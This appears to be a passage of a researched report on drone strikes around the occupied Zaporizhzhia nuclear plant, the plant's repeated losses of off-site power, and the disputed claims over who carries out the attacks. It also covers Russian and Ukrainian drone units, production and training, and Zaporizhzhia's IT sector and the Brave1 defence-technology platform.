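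That June, damage to a substation left Enerhodar, where most of the plant's staff live, without electricity for 16 hours. The IAEA team saw the damaged transformer, but the report that a drone caused the damage came from the plant.

On 17 August 2024 an explosion hit the road around the site, near the ponds that cool water by spraying it into the air and about 100 metres from the main power line. The inspectors visited and said the damage seemed to come from a drone carrying explosives. The plant's management blamed Ukraine. Nobody was hurt.

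After a drone reportedly hit the roof of the plant's training centre, just outside the perimeter, the Russian-installed administration refused to let the IAEA inspect the building, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA reports drone attack on training center at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. The strike was the third reported attack on the centre that year.

### Spring 2026: the laboratory and the turbine building

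On 27 April 2026 the plant told the IAEA that a drone attack had killed one person at its transport workshop, a few kilometres from the site. The IAEA's *Update 348* (2026) passes on this report without naming an attacker or describing an inspection.

On 3 May the plant reported a drone attack on its external radiation laboratory, also outside the perimeter. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the inspectors asked to see the laboratory and got in the next day. According to UNN's *IAEA recorded damage to equipment of ZNPP laboratory following drone strike*, they found that some of its weather instruments no longer worked. Such instruments help predict where the wind will carry radioactive material in an accident. By mid-July more than two-thirds of the plant's off-site radiation monitoring stations appeared to have stopped transmitting because of damage or power cuts.

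The most serious hit on the site itself came on 30 May, when a drone struck the turbine building next to the Unit 6 reactor. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says turbine building damage 'consistent with impact of a drone'* reports that inspectors saw a damaged metal access hatch several levels up, a few pieces of debris, and the burnt remains of optical fibre on the ground the next morning. They had to take shelter when they heard drones nearby and gunfire aimed at the drones. Radiation levels were normal.

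The inspectors also asked to see the inside. They later recorded a hole in the wall and damage to the metal cladding of an empty pipe several metres from the point of impact (Euromaidan Press, *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine’s nuclear sites*, 2026). The IAEA called the incident the first military activity to affect the site directly since April 2024.

Rosatom said immediately that the drone was Ukrainian and had not affected key equipment, according to News On AIR (2026). In July its head, Alexei Likhachev, met the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and described a drone that had gone through the roof, according to Говорит Москва's *Лихачёв заявил о 460 беспилотных атаках на ЗАЭС за несколько месяцев* (2026). The inspectors had recorded a hole in the wall. Ukraine denied the attack.

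### Summer and autumn 2026: Enerhodar and the plant's workers

Drones next attacked a fire station in Enerhodar on 30 June. The station would back up the plant's own fire brigade in a large emergency. Xinhua's *Drone attacks damage fire station backing Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, says IAEA chief* (2026) reports that the inspectors visited the following day and saw damage to the building and several fire engines, which had largely put the station out of action. Rosatom listed the attack among what it called targeted attacks on the town's essential services.

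The plant said that more drone attacks on 12 July injured or killed several people, including plant workers, and that drones hit homes, shops, the fire station and the hospital the next day. The inspectors saw smoke in the direction of the hospital. The plant also reported that a drone attacked a staff transport vehicle on 14 July without hurting anyone.

A day later Russia told the IAEA that a drone had killed the plant's chief engineer, Alexander Yakovlev. Rosatom said the drone hit his vehicle at the boundary between the plant's industrial site and the town, also killing a driver, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026). Grossi condemned the "reported incident", wording that reflected how little the IAEA had been able to check.

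On 2 August Likhachev said that an overnight Ukrainian drone strike had hit the gallery connecting all the plant's power units, according to Sputnik's *Situation in Energodar Remains Extremely Tense as Ukrainian Attacks Continue Daily* (2026).

Later that month the IAEA itself announced three incidents on the site. On 25 August a drone injured two workers near the cooling pond, according to Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi'den Zaporijya Nükleer Santrali'ne İHA saldırısı sonrası itidal çağrısı*. The next day one drone exploded in the dry spent fuel storage area, and another hit a sprinkler system at the reactor units, probably part of the spray cooling. Radiation levels stayed stable. Teknisk Ukeblad's *IAEA*, which summarises the announcement, does not make clear whether the inspectors examined the damage and does not name an attacker.

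Most reports in the autumn were about deaths. The IAEA said it had been told that a drone attack on 29 October killed a worker, reportedly a welder at the plant's central repair workshop, but it did not say where the attack happened or who carried it out (EconoTimes, *IAEA Says It Was Told Zaporizhzhia Plant Worker Died in Drone Attack*, 2026). On 9 November drones killed an electrician from the nuclear plant on his way to work and a worker from a thermal power plant. Rosatom blamed Ukraine. Katola (2026), in *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*, counted three deaths of nuclear plant staff in the IAEA's record since 29 October, one of them based only on an allegation by Russian officials.

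Drone attacks on people can make the plant less safe even when they happen far from a reactor, because operators may have to make careful decisions just after driving to work under drones or while their families shelter from them in Enerhodar. One of the IAEA's basic conditions for nuclear safety in wartime is that operators are free from "undue pressure".

### Twenty-eight power losses

By December 2026 the plant had lost all off-site power 28 times since the invasion began. The first 12 losses occurred over almost four years and the next 16 in less than one. Thirteen of them came in the four months to mid-August 2026, including those on 1, 4 and 8 August. The loss on 1 August lasted almost two hours, according to 24 Канал's *На оккупированной Запорожской АЭС произошел 23-й блэкаут* (2026).

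The plant had ten outside power lines before the war. By spring 2026 it depended on one, the 330-kilovolt Ferosplavna-1 line, so any fault on that line cut off all outside power. The main line, the 750-kilovolt Dniprovska, had been out since 24 March. The IAEA's *Update 346* (2026) explains that the damaged cables hung above the Dnipro, which is the front line in this area.

Repairing the line took months of negotiation for a local ceasefire, then mine clearance and work on high pylons. Crews finished by late June, but the line still could not carry power. World Nuclear News' *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA* (2026) attributes the delay to damage in May at a substation 100 km to the north-west. The Dniprovska line was still out of use in late November.

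None of the IAEA's published explanations for these losses establishes a link to a drone:

- The IAEA's *Update 333* attributes the 12th loss, on 13 December 2025, to widespread military activity that disrupted Ukraine's grid.
- After the 15th, on 26 April 2026, the inspectors were still discussing the causes of three recent losses with the plant.
- The cause of the 25th, on 8 August, was unknown at the time, according to Vesti.ru's *МАГАТЭ сообщило о третьей за неделю потере внешнего питания ЗАЭС* (2026).
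- The 28th, on 25 November, was "reportedly" the result of military activity.

Drones may well have caused some of them, since cables and transformers are easy targets, but shells, missiles and ordinary faults on an overstretched grid can do the same.

Two of the later losses of power lasted long enough to raise concerns about diesel supplies. Ukraine's nuclear operator, Energoatom, announced the 27th loss on 20 August, according to DonPress' *На оккупированной ЗАЭС произошел 27-й блэкаут* (2026). By 29 August the plant had been without off-site power for more than a week, according to CNA's *Ukraine's nuclear plant has lost power supply* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *IAEA warns Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant could face total blackout in 10 days* (2026) reported that it had enough generator fuel for about ten more days. The three drone incidents of 25 and 26 August therefore happened while the plant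 was running on its generators. Safety planners most want to avoid this combination, although the damage was limited.

During the plant's 28th loss of off-site power, staff cut electricity use to make their generator fuel last. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that four generators started automatically on 25 November. Staff later shut down two of them, turned off the site's heating and stopped every pump that removes heat from the reactors, leaving only the spent fuel pool pumps at Units 1 and 6 running. The reactor water stayed within its temperature limits but began to warm, so staff would have to restart the reactor pumps from time to time. With two generators running, the plant had fuel for more than ten days.

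On 1 December the plant told the IAEA that it had received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly its first delivery since March. On 5 December a ninth local ceasefire allowed crews to repair Ferosplavna-1 while an IAEA team watched, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). The plant's Russian management, quoted in New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026), and Energoatom, cited in NV's *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine’s power grid* (2026), both said that power returned that day.

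### The dispute over who is attacking

Rosatom blames Ukraine, but its attack figures are hard to reconcile. On 14 September it counted more than 750 drone and artillery strikes on the plant and Enerhodar in four and a half months, according to Sputnik's *Zaporozhye Power Plant Subjected to Over 750 Strikes by Ukrainian Drones* (2026). Two weeks later Likhachev told Putin there had been more than 8,000 drone attacks and 1,100 shellings since May, according to Life.ru's *Более 8 тысяч атак дронов и 1100 обстрелов* (2026). If both figures measured the same thing, Ukraine would have had to launch over 500 drones a day in those two weeks. Rosatom may have counted hits in the first figure and every drone its defenders noticed in the second.

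Likhachev then claimed that Ukraine had carried out 790 drone strikes on Enerhodar in a single week of late November (Алешин, 2026, *Лихачев сообщил, что за неделю ВСУ нанесли по Энергодару 790 ударов дронами*). That would be about 113 a day, and more than Rosatom's September total for four and a half months. The IAEA's reports of individual attacks support the view that Enerhodar is attacked often, but they cannot confirm a total. Likhachev also says that 15 Rosatom workers have died in the town.

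Ukraine mainly argues that it has no reason to hit its own plant. After the turbine building strike, its Southern Defence Forces said that Ukrainian troops fully understood the consequences of any action involving a nuclear facility. The statement, quoted in ABC News' *IAEA issues Ukraine nuclear plant warning after Russia alleges Zaporizhzhia attack* (2026), accused Russia of inventing the attack to discredit Ukraine. It noted that Russia had published no high-quality images of the damage and said that Ukraine had no drone that could have caused it. The inspectors' findings weaken both points, since the damage they saw was real and a small drone can easily make a hole and tear some cladding.

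The argument about motive is stronger for the reactors than for the area around them. In the same statement, the Ukrainian military accused Russia of keeping weapons, troops and jamming equipment at the plant. If that is true, Ukraine has military targets there, and a drone aimed at one of them could hit something else. Enerhodar is a Russian-held town within range of Ukrainian drones, so the simplest explanation for months of attacks on its vehicles and services is that Ukrainian crews carried them out, though the public evidence doesn't prove this for any single death.

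If the burnt optical cable found on 31 May came from the drone that hit the turbine building, a pilot was probably in control until impact, so jamming does not explain the hit. No source has linked a self-targeting drone to the plant. The launch point was probably within about 20 km of the plant. ABC News puts the nearest part of the front around 30 miles (48 km) away, which would rule out a launch from Ukrainian lines, but the IAEA places the front on the river, well within range.

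The cable is not evidence of which army flew the drone, because both sides use fibre-optic drones. An unbroken cable might have led towards the launch site, but the burnt scraps on the ground cannot be traced that way, and they could have come from a different drone.

Vesti.ru reported in July that Likhachev had urged the IAEA to condemn Ukraine publicly, arguing that the agency's silence encourages more reckless attacks. Grossi said in 2024 that the agency does not assign blame because its inspectors would need "indisputable evidence" of where a weapon came from. A serial number, recorded flight data or a traceable cable might provide that. But Russia controls the site and the wreckage, and the inspectors usually arrive a day or so after the explosion.

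## Who builds the drones and trains the crews

No international inspectors visit the drone workshops and operator schools in the Russian-held part of the oblast, so outsiders know even less about them than about the nuclear plant. Almost every report on them comes from Ukrainian officials, the Ukrainian military or resistance groups. Secrecy limits what outsiders know about the Ukrainian side, because a workshop that publishes its address risks a missile strike.

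### Russian parts and workshops

Some of the Molniyas come from Taganrog, a Russian city on the Sea of Azov less than 200 km east of Berdiansk. After Ukrainian forces hit the Atlant-Aero plant there in April 2026, Ukraine's General Staff said the plant made Molniya-type drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian missiles reportedly strike Russian drone plant*. Euromaidan Press says the Molniya is built close to the front. Both may be true, since a plywood aircraft is easy to ship in pieces and finish in a shed near the front. If so, a fire at one factory would not stop the supply for long. The electronics, including the Nvidia computer in the AI version, come from further away. It is unclear who writes the targeting software.

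Reports of drone assembly inside the oblast go back at least to October 2023. Ivan Fedorov, then the mayor of Melitopol, a city Russia controlled, said that a Russian unit called the "Sudoplatov Battalion" had set up small-scale drone production with fighters from all over Russia, according to Obozrevatel's *Russia wants to produce drones in the occupied territory* (2023).

On 3 February 2026 the General Staff announced a strike on a pilot-training centre and an FPV drone production site near the village of Komysh-Zoria, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Hits FPV Drone Training, Production Sites, Russian EW Station*. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine strikes Russian drone factory and EW station in occupied territories* (2026) describes a single centre that did both jobs. Combining them would make sense, since trainees crash a lot of drones and staff in a workshop next door can repair them and quickly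 learn what breaks. The claim that the strike hit these targets rests on the General Staff's word.

### Rubikon and the 50th Varyag Brigade

Rubikon, whose crews hunted Ukrainian supply vehicles around Huliaipole in 2025, is formally a centre for testing advanced unmanned technology. Russia created it in August 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine hits Russia's most dangerous high-tech formation in Donetsk Oblast*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine rips through Russia's elite Rubikon drone lab* cites unnamed experts who put its strength at about 5,000. A Ukrainian intelligence officer with the callsign Azimut said that Russian military intelligence and the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, were behind Rubikon.

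Ukraine's special operations forces say that Rubikon operates nearly every type of Russian attack and reconnaissance drone except the Shahed and the similar Gerbera. The list in Euromaidan Press' *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* includes Lancets, Molniyas, ordinary and fibre-optic FPV drones, three types of reconnaissance drone and sea drones. A unit with so many types of drone can compare a new one with the alternatives on the same stretch of front. If it also trains pilots, as Ukraine says it does in Berdiansk, it can teach them what worked.

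According to preliminary Ukrainian assessments, the 50th Varyag Unmanned Systems Brigade is the main operator of the AI Molniya, and Rubikon works alongside it. Euromaidan Press counts both among the formations that Russia uses to test its newest drones on the Zaporizhzhia front, but does not explain how Ukraine identified the brigade. The front is a realistic place to test whether a drone can operate without radio, because a large city is within a Molniya's range and there are jammers along the way.

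The results seem to reach the manufacturers, since Russian developers fitted Supercam scout drones with a defence against interceptors after Ukraine began ramming them. How the results get there is mostly guesswork.

### Strikes on Rubikon's bases

Ukraine's most detailed claim about the Russian training system concerns a strike on the permanent base of a Rubikon unit in Berdiansk, which its Southern Group of Forces announced on 28 November 2026. The attack destroyed a pilot-training base, living quarters and drone stores and also hit commanders, according to the statement in NV's *Ukrainian forces hit Rubikon base in Berdiansk, killing over 30 Russian troops*. NV's headline presents the deaths as fact, while Focus reported that Russian losses "may" amount to over 30 dead and up to 70 wounded. The military released a video of the hits, which is decent evidence that something struck the buildings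 but doesn't help establish how many people were inside.

The number of strikes is also unclear. The Southern Group announced one near Berdiansk on 9 November but gave no results. The General Staff reported a strike on the unit in Berdiansk on 24 November, according to *Ukraine says the Russian drone unit that hunts Ukrainian logistics became the target* (Vivdych, 2026). The statement of 28 November may describe a new attack or give fuller results for an earlier one.

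If the casualty figures are right, Rubikon lost about 2% of its reported strength. Losing instructors and commanders would weaken it by more than that percentage. Euromaidan Press wrote in March that Ukrainian forces had "dismantled" Rubikon, but those forces were still attacking its bases eight months later.

Other reported strikes hit operators at work or in their quarters:

- Ukraine's military intelligence said in September 2025 that it had killed at least four drone operators in a van at Melitopol airfield. Its video shows the van leaving a facility but not the explosion, and Terajima, in *Ukraine's military intelligence claims killing Russian drone operators in occupied Melitopol*, wrote that The Kyiv Independent could not verify the claim.
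- In February 2026 drones destroyed a Rubikon post for remote piloting in the village of Vysoke, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Forces Destroy Russian Rubikon Drone Tech Hub in Donetsk Region*.
- On 6 July an attack hit the Azovkabel plant in Berdiansk. Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a Ukrainian centre that studies the occupation, said that Russian troops used the site and that there was information about drone units there. DonPress also cites NASA's satellite fire-mapping service, a rare source outside the war, although heat seen from orbit cannot identify the occupants of a building.

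None of these reports mentions a drone workshop or operator school in Enerhodar. Drones fly around the town, but the launch sites on the Russian side of the river are not on public record.

### Drone lessons in occupied schools

Schools in Melitopol replaced the subject "Defence of Ukraine" with "Ensuring Security and Defending the Motherland". Pupils assemble and program attack drones under an instructor, according to UNN's *In Melitopol, schoolchildren are taught to assemble drones for the Russian army*. Berdiansk's Ukrainian administration said that a drone laboratory for schoolchildren in the city has quadcopter kits, control systems and training stands (Ukrinform's *In Berdiansk, Russians train schoolchildren to participate in war against Ukraine*). The Yellow Ribbon resistance movement said that occupation officials were spending money meant for school supplies on classrooms for drone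 repair and net weaving (Ukrinform's *Occupiers setting up classrooms for drone repairs, net weaving in schools*).

The National Resistance Center's *Occupiers take Ukrainian children for drone training* describes a plan to take about 100 teenagers aged 14 to 17 from occupied areas to a camp in Russia's Krasnodar region to learn to fly drones. The teenagers belonged to Yunarmiya, the Russian "youth army". Every school in the occupied parts of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson oblasts had to set up a Yunarmiya branch, and some children reportedly applied to join to "avoid problems". Hromadske Radio's *Occupants create militaristic camps for Ukrainian teenagers in Zaporizhzhia* (2024) reports that a military training centre called Voin ("warrior") was also due to open at a children's camp in Zaporizhzhia Oblast, but the subjects it lists are firearms and engineering, not drones.

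UNN reported that advertisements in Melitopol in June 2026 offered high pay and safe service in drone units, and that the National Resistance Center attributed them to heavy Russian losses. According to Euromaidan Press, Rubikon also recruits through a youth programme connected to United Russia, the ruling party. The programme reportedly trains thousands of 16- and 17-year-olds as drone pilots, whom Russia will mobilise at 18. Euromaidan Press gives no source for this, and the programme is not specific to Zaporizhzhia.

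The National Resistance Center, a Ukrainian government body, is the source for the Melitopol lessons, the Krasnodar camp, the Voin centre and the advertisements, so these reports do not independently confirm one another. Instructions from Putin give the general picture better support. Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group reports that he told the sports ministry and the drone-racing federation to lower their minimum ages, with a national championship from 2026 open to children as young as seven. The instructions show that Russia wants children to fly drones, which makes the Ukrainian accounts easier to believe, although racing a drone is very different from assembling one that carries explosives.

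If the accounts are accurate, the recruitment breaks the law of occupation. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power from forcing civilians into its armed forces or using pressure or propaganda to get them to volunteer.

### Zaporizhzhia's software companies

Before the invasion, Zaporizhzhia city had a modest but growing IT sector. The fullest description is an article from about 2021 by Redwerk, a software company that started there in 2005 with three people. Redwerk wrote that a Ukrainian job site had listed about 30 tech companies in the city in 2014. Its own survey found more than 70, including six large companies that had only a small part of their staff there. Redwerk was promoting the city to foreign clients, so its description of a "booming" community may be exaggerated.

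Most of these companies built websites and mobile apps for customers abroad. The city's product companies made video tools, accounting software and dating apps. A few had skills closer to those used in drone development, including one that developed software for small devices and another that analysed satellite images. Three local colleges and universities taught software engineering, and one also offered courses in AI and robotics.

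The war's effect on the sector is poorly documented. One company on Redwerk's list, with more than 750 employees in total, had an office in Berdiansk, which Russia has occupied since 2022. In Zaporizhzhia city, companies have had to work through air attacks and power cuts. Programmers can move away and keep their jobs, so a company may survive even if its staff leave the city. No comparable survey seems to have appeared since the invasion, and any figure for how many programmers left would be a guess.

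### Which body is the "Zaporizhzhia IT Cluster"?

The name most likely refers to the Zaporizhzhia Cluster of Information Technologies and Innovations, or ZCITI. A cluster here is an association of companies, universities and public bodies that share contacts and projects. Zaporizhzhia Polytechnic's *The founding meeting of the public association* is undated but was online by 6 May 2026. The cluster probably formed not long before that date. At a regional administration meeting on clusters on 27 June, apparently in 2025, the speaker on IT came from the Kharkiv IT Cluster, according to the Zaporizhzhia Chamber of Commerce and Industry.

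There is no sign of an earlier IT cluster in the city. Judging by the dates, the Polytechnic signed an agreement in March 2024 with the Kharkiv cluster, which had more than 320 member companies and offered students internships, workshops and guest lectures (Zaporizhzhia Polytechnic's *Memorandum of Cooperation with the Kharkiv IT Cluster*). A local cluster would have been the obvious partner if one had existed.

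Zaporizhzhia already had an engineering cluster, called EAM or IAM in English, for "Engineering-Automation-Mechanical Engineering". It helps run the Zaporizhzhia European Digital Innovation Hub, part of a European network that helps small companies and public bodies adopt digital technology. ZCITI is a separate association, but largely the same people lead all three.

| Body | Origin | Who runs it or belongs to it |
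|---|---|---|
| EAM Cluster | Founding meeting on 30 September 2020 | 18 full members in June 2025; director Andriy Karpenko |
| Digital Innovation Hub | Joint project of existing bodies | Polytechnic as coordinator, EAM Cluster, Chamber of Commerce; a cyber warfare institute as associated partner |
| ZCITI | Founding meeting by May 2026 | Board chaired by the Polytechnic's rector, Viktor Greshta |

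The EAM figures come from a presentation published by the regional administration. The European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *ZP EDIH* lists the hub's partners. Karpenko and Andriy Kuts, vice-president of the Chamber, represent their organisations in the hub and also sit on ZCITI's board. The other two board members come from the companies Gray Matter Software and Impulse. The Polytechnic has published the names of the board members but not a full list of ZCITI's members.

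ZCITI says it aims to pool resources, develop the region's IT and innovation, support start-ups and help specialists improve their skills, but it does not list defence as an aim.

### What defence work is on record

There is no evidence that ZCITI, its two business board members in their role there, or the EAM Cluster builds drones or trains crews. The European Digital Innovation Hub of Zaporizhzhia's profile gives its work in defence three points out of five and in aviation two, with full marks for robotics and AI. These ratings describe what the hub offers. Zaporizhzhia Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *European Digital Innovation Hub of Zaporizhzhia presented to the Council of Entrepreneurs* mentions consulting, training and help with European funding, but no weapons project.

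The Polytechnic has done a little more with drones. It was the educational partner in a three-day course on how drones work and how to program and design them, run with a university in Lviv (Zaporizhzhia Polytechnic's *Participation in the project — Lviv Drone Academy «DrDron»*). In late October 2026 the university reported that Greshta had met the managers of Athlon Avia, a Ukrainian maker of military reconnaissance drones, to discuss research and the training of specialists.

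The university also ran a two-month drone club for pupils in grades 8 and 9. They learned to maintain and fly quadcopters and take pictures with them, according to Zaporizhzhia Polytechnic's *Circle «School of drone operators»*. The club's official purpose is civilian, as is that of the Berdiansk laboratory. The Ukrainian administration argues that the laboratory's equipment lets children practise military reconnaissance, and that an occupying army stands to gain from this.

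Public sources name no drone manufacturer based in Zaporizhzhia. Russia attacks such workshops, so several may operate without publicity. The equipment known to be used on this front, such as the TFL-1 module and General Cherry's interceptors, comes from companies that supply units across the country. There is also little public information about where Ukrainian crews on this front train.

### From a prototype to the army

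A team in Zaporizhzhia with a promising drone or piece of software would normally turn to Brave1, a state platform for defence technology that Ukraine launched in 2023. United24 Media's *Inside Brave1, the Tech Hub Powering Ukraine's Battlefield Innovations* explains that Ukraine created the platform because it had fewer tanks and guns than Russia, and the state could help engineers by paying for development and placing orders.

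The team registers its product online, and experts assess whether it would be useful to the armed forces. If they approve, the team can apply for a grant and get help with testing. Brave1 also puts developers in touch with military units and investors, as it describes in IT Ukraine Association's *Brave1 Gathers Global Leaders of Defence Technologies* (2025). Before the army can buy the product as standard equipment, the defence ministry has to approve it for supply, a step called codification. Units then report faults, ask for changes and, if they like the product, order more. The reward points that crews earn for confirmed hits give them some say in which products succeed.

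By September 2025, more than 2,100 developers had registered over 4,600 products, and Brave1 had awarded more than 600 grants worth $52.4 million, according to The Next Web (2025). The grants averaged about $87,000, enough for prototypes and tests but not for a factory. At most about one product in eight had received a grant. Private investors typically put $1 million to $3 million into a young drone company, so a team that wants to produce at scale needs private investment or a large state order.

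These totals are not broken down by region, so they do not show whether any Zaporizhzhia team has made it through. Such a team would have the advantage of being close enough to the front for crews to bring in a faulty drone and explain the problem in person on the same day. But its workshop would be within range of Russian glide bombs, which is a good reason to build the drones elsewhere.
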